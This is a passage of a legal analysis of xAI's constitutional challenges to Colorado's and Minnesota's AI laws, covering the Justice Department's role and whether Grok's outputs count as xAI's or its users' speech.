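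The administration also has reasons to be careful with a law on sexual images. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and his order calls for federal legislation to override state AI laws but says the proposal should spare laws on child safety. Minnesota could claim that exception for only part of its statute, which also protects adults. The exception also limits only what the administration asks of Congress, not which laws the task force may challenge. Still, it suggests where the White House expects resistance. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal again singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

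The two cases also differ in whether the Justice Department had a right to join. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal-protection suit that the attorney general certifies as important, and Domenico cited that right when he let the department into the Colorado suit. xAI's Minnesota complaint contains no equal-protection claim, so the department had no right to join it. The department could have asked the judge's permission to join or sued Minnesota itself, but in August it filed only a statement of interest.

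### Whose speech the courts have protected

The compelled-speech argument has fared better in decisions where courts gave reasons, but its one appellate win concerned a company's opinions, and Bernal declined at an early stage to apply that ruling to facts about data. The argument that a state is restricting what people may make with Grok has led to an Eighth Circuit injunction, which is more useful to xAI for now, though the court did not explain its decision.

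None of the rulings in these cases holds that a model's output is its developer's speech. X's own staff would have had to write the reports at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, and a developer's staff must likewise write the summary that AB 2013 requires. Bernal found that nothing in AB 2013 was aimed at Grok's answers, so he did not need to decide whose speech they are.

xAI's Colorado complaint treats what Grok writes as xAI's speech and describes the human choices behind it, such as which sources go into the training data. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing a model is itself expressive. Less than four months later, in Minnesota, the company described Grok's pictures as its users' creations.

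A careful lawyer could defend both statements. Grok's answers to thousands of people asking about racial justice share something that comes from xAI, while the idea for a satirical picture comes mostly from the user. But xAI trains the image generator too, and a judge may wonder why training makes an essay the company's speech but leaves a fake nude as the user's. In Colorado, xAI also claimed that the law burdened users' speech, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes. If the company renews its challenge once Colorado's new rules are final, Domenico could rule for it on that narrower ground without deciding whether Grok's output is xAI's speech.
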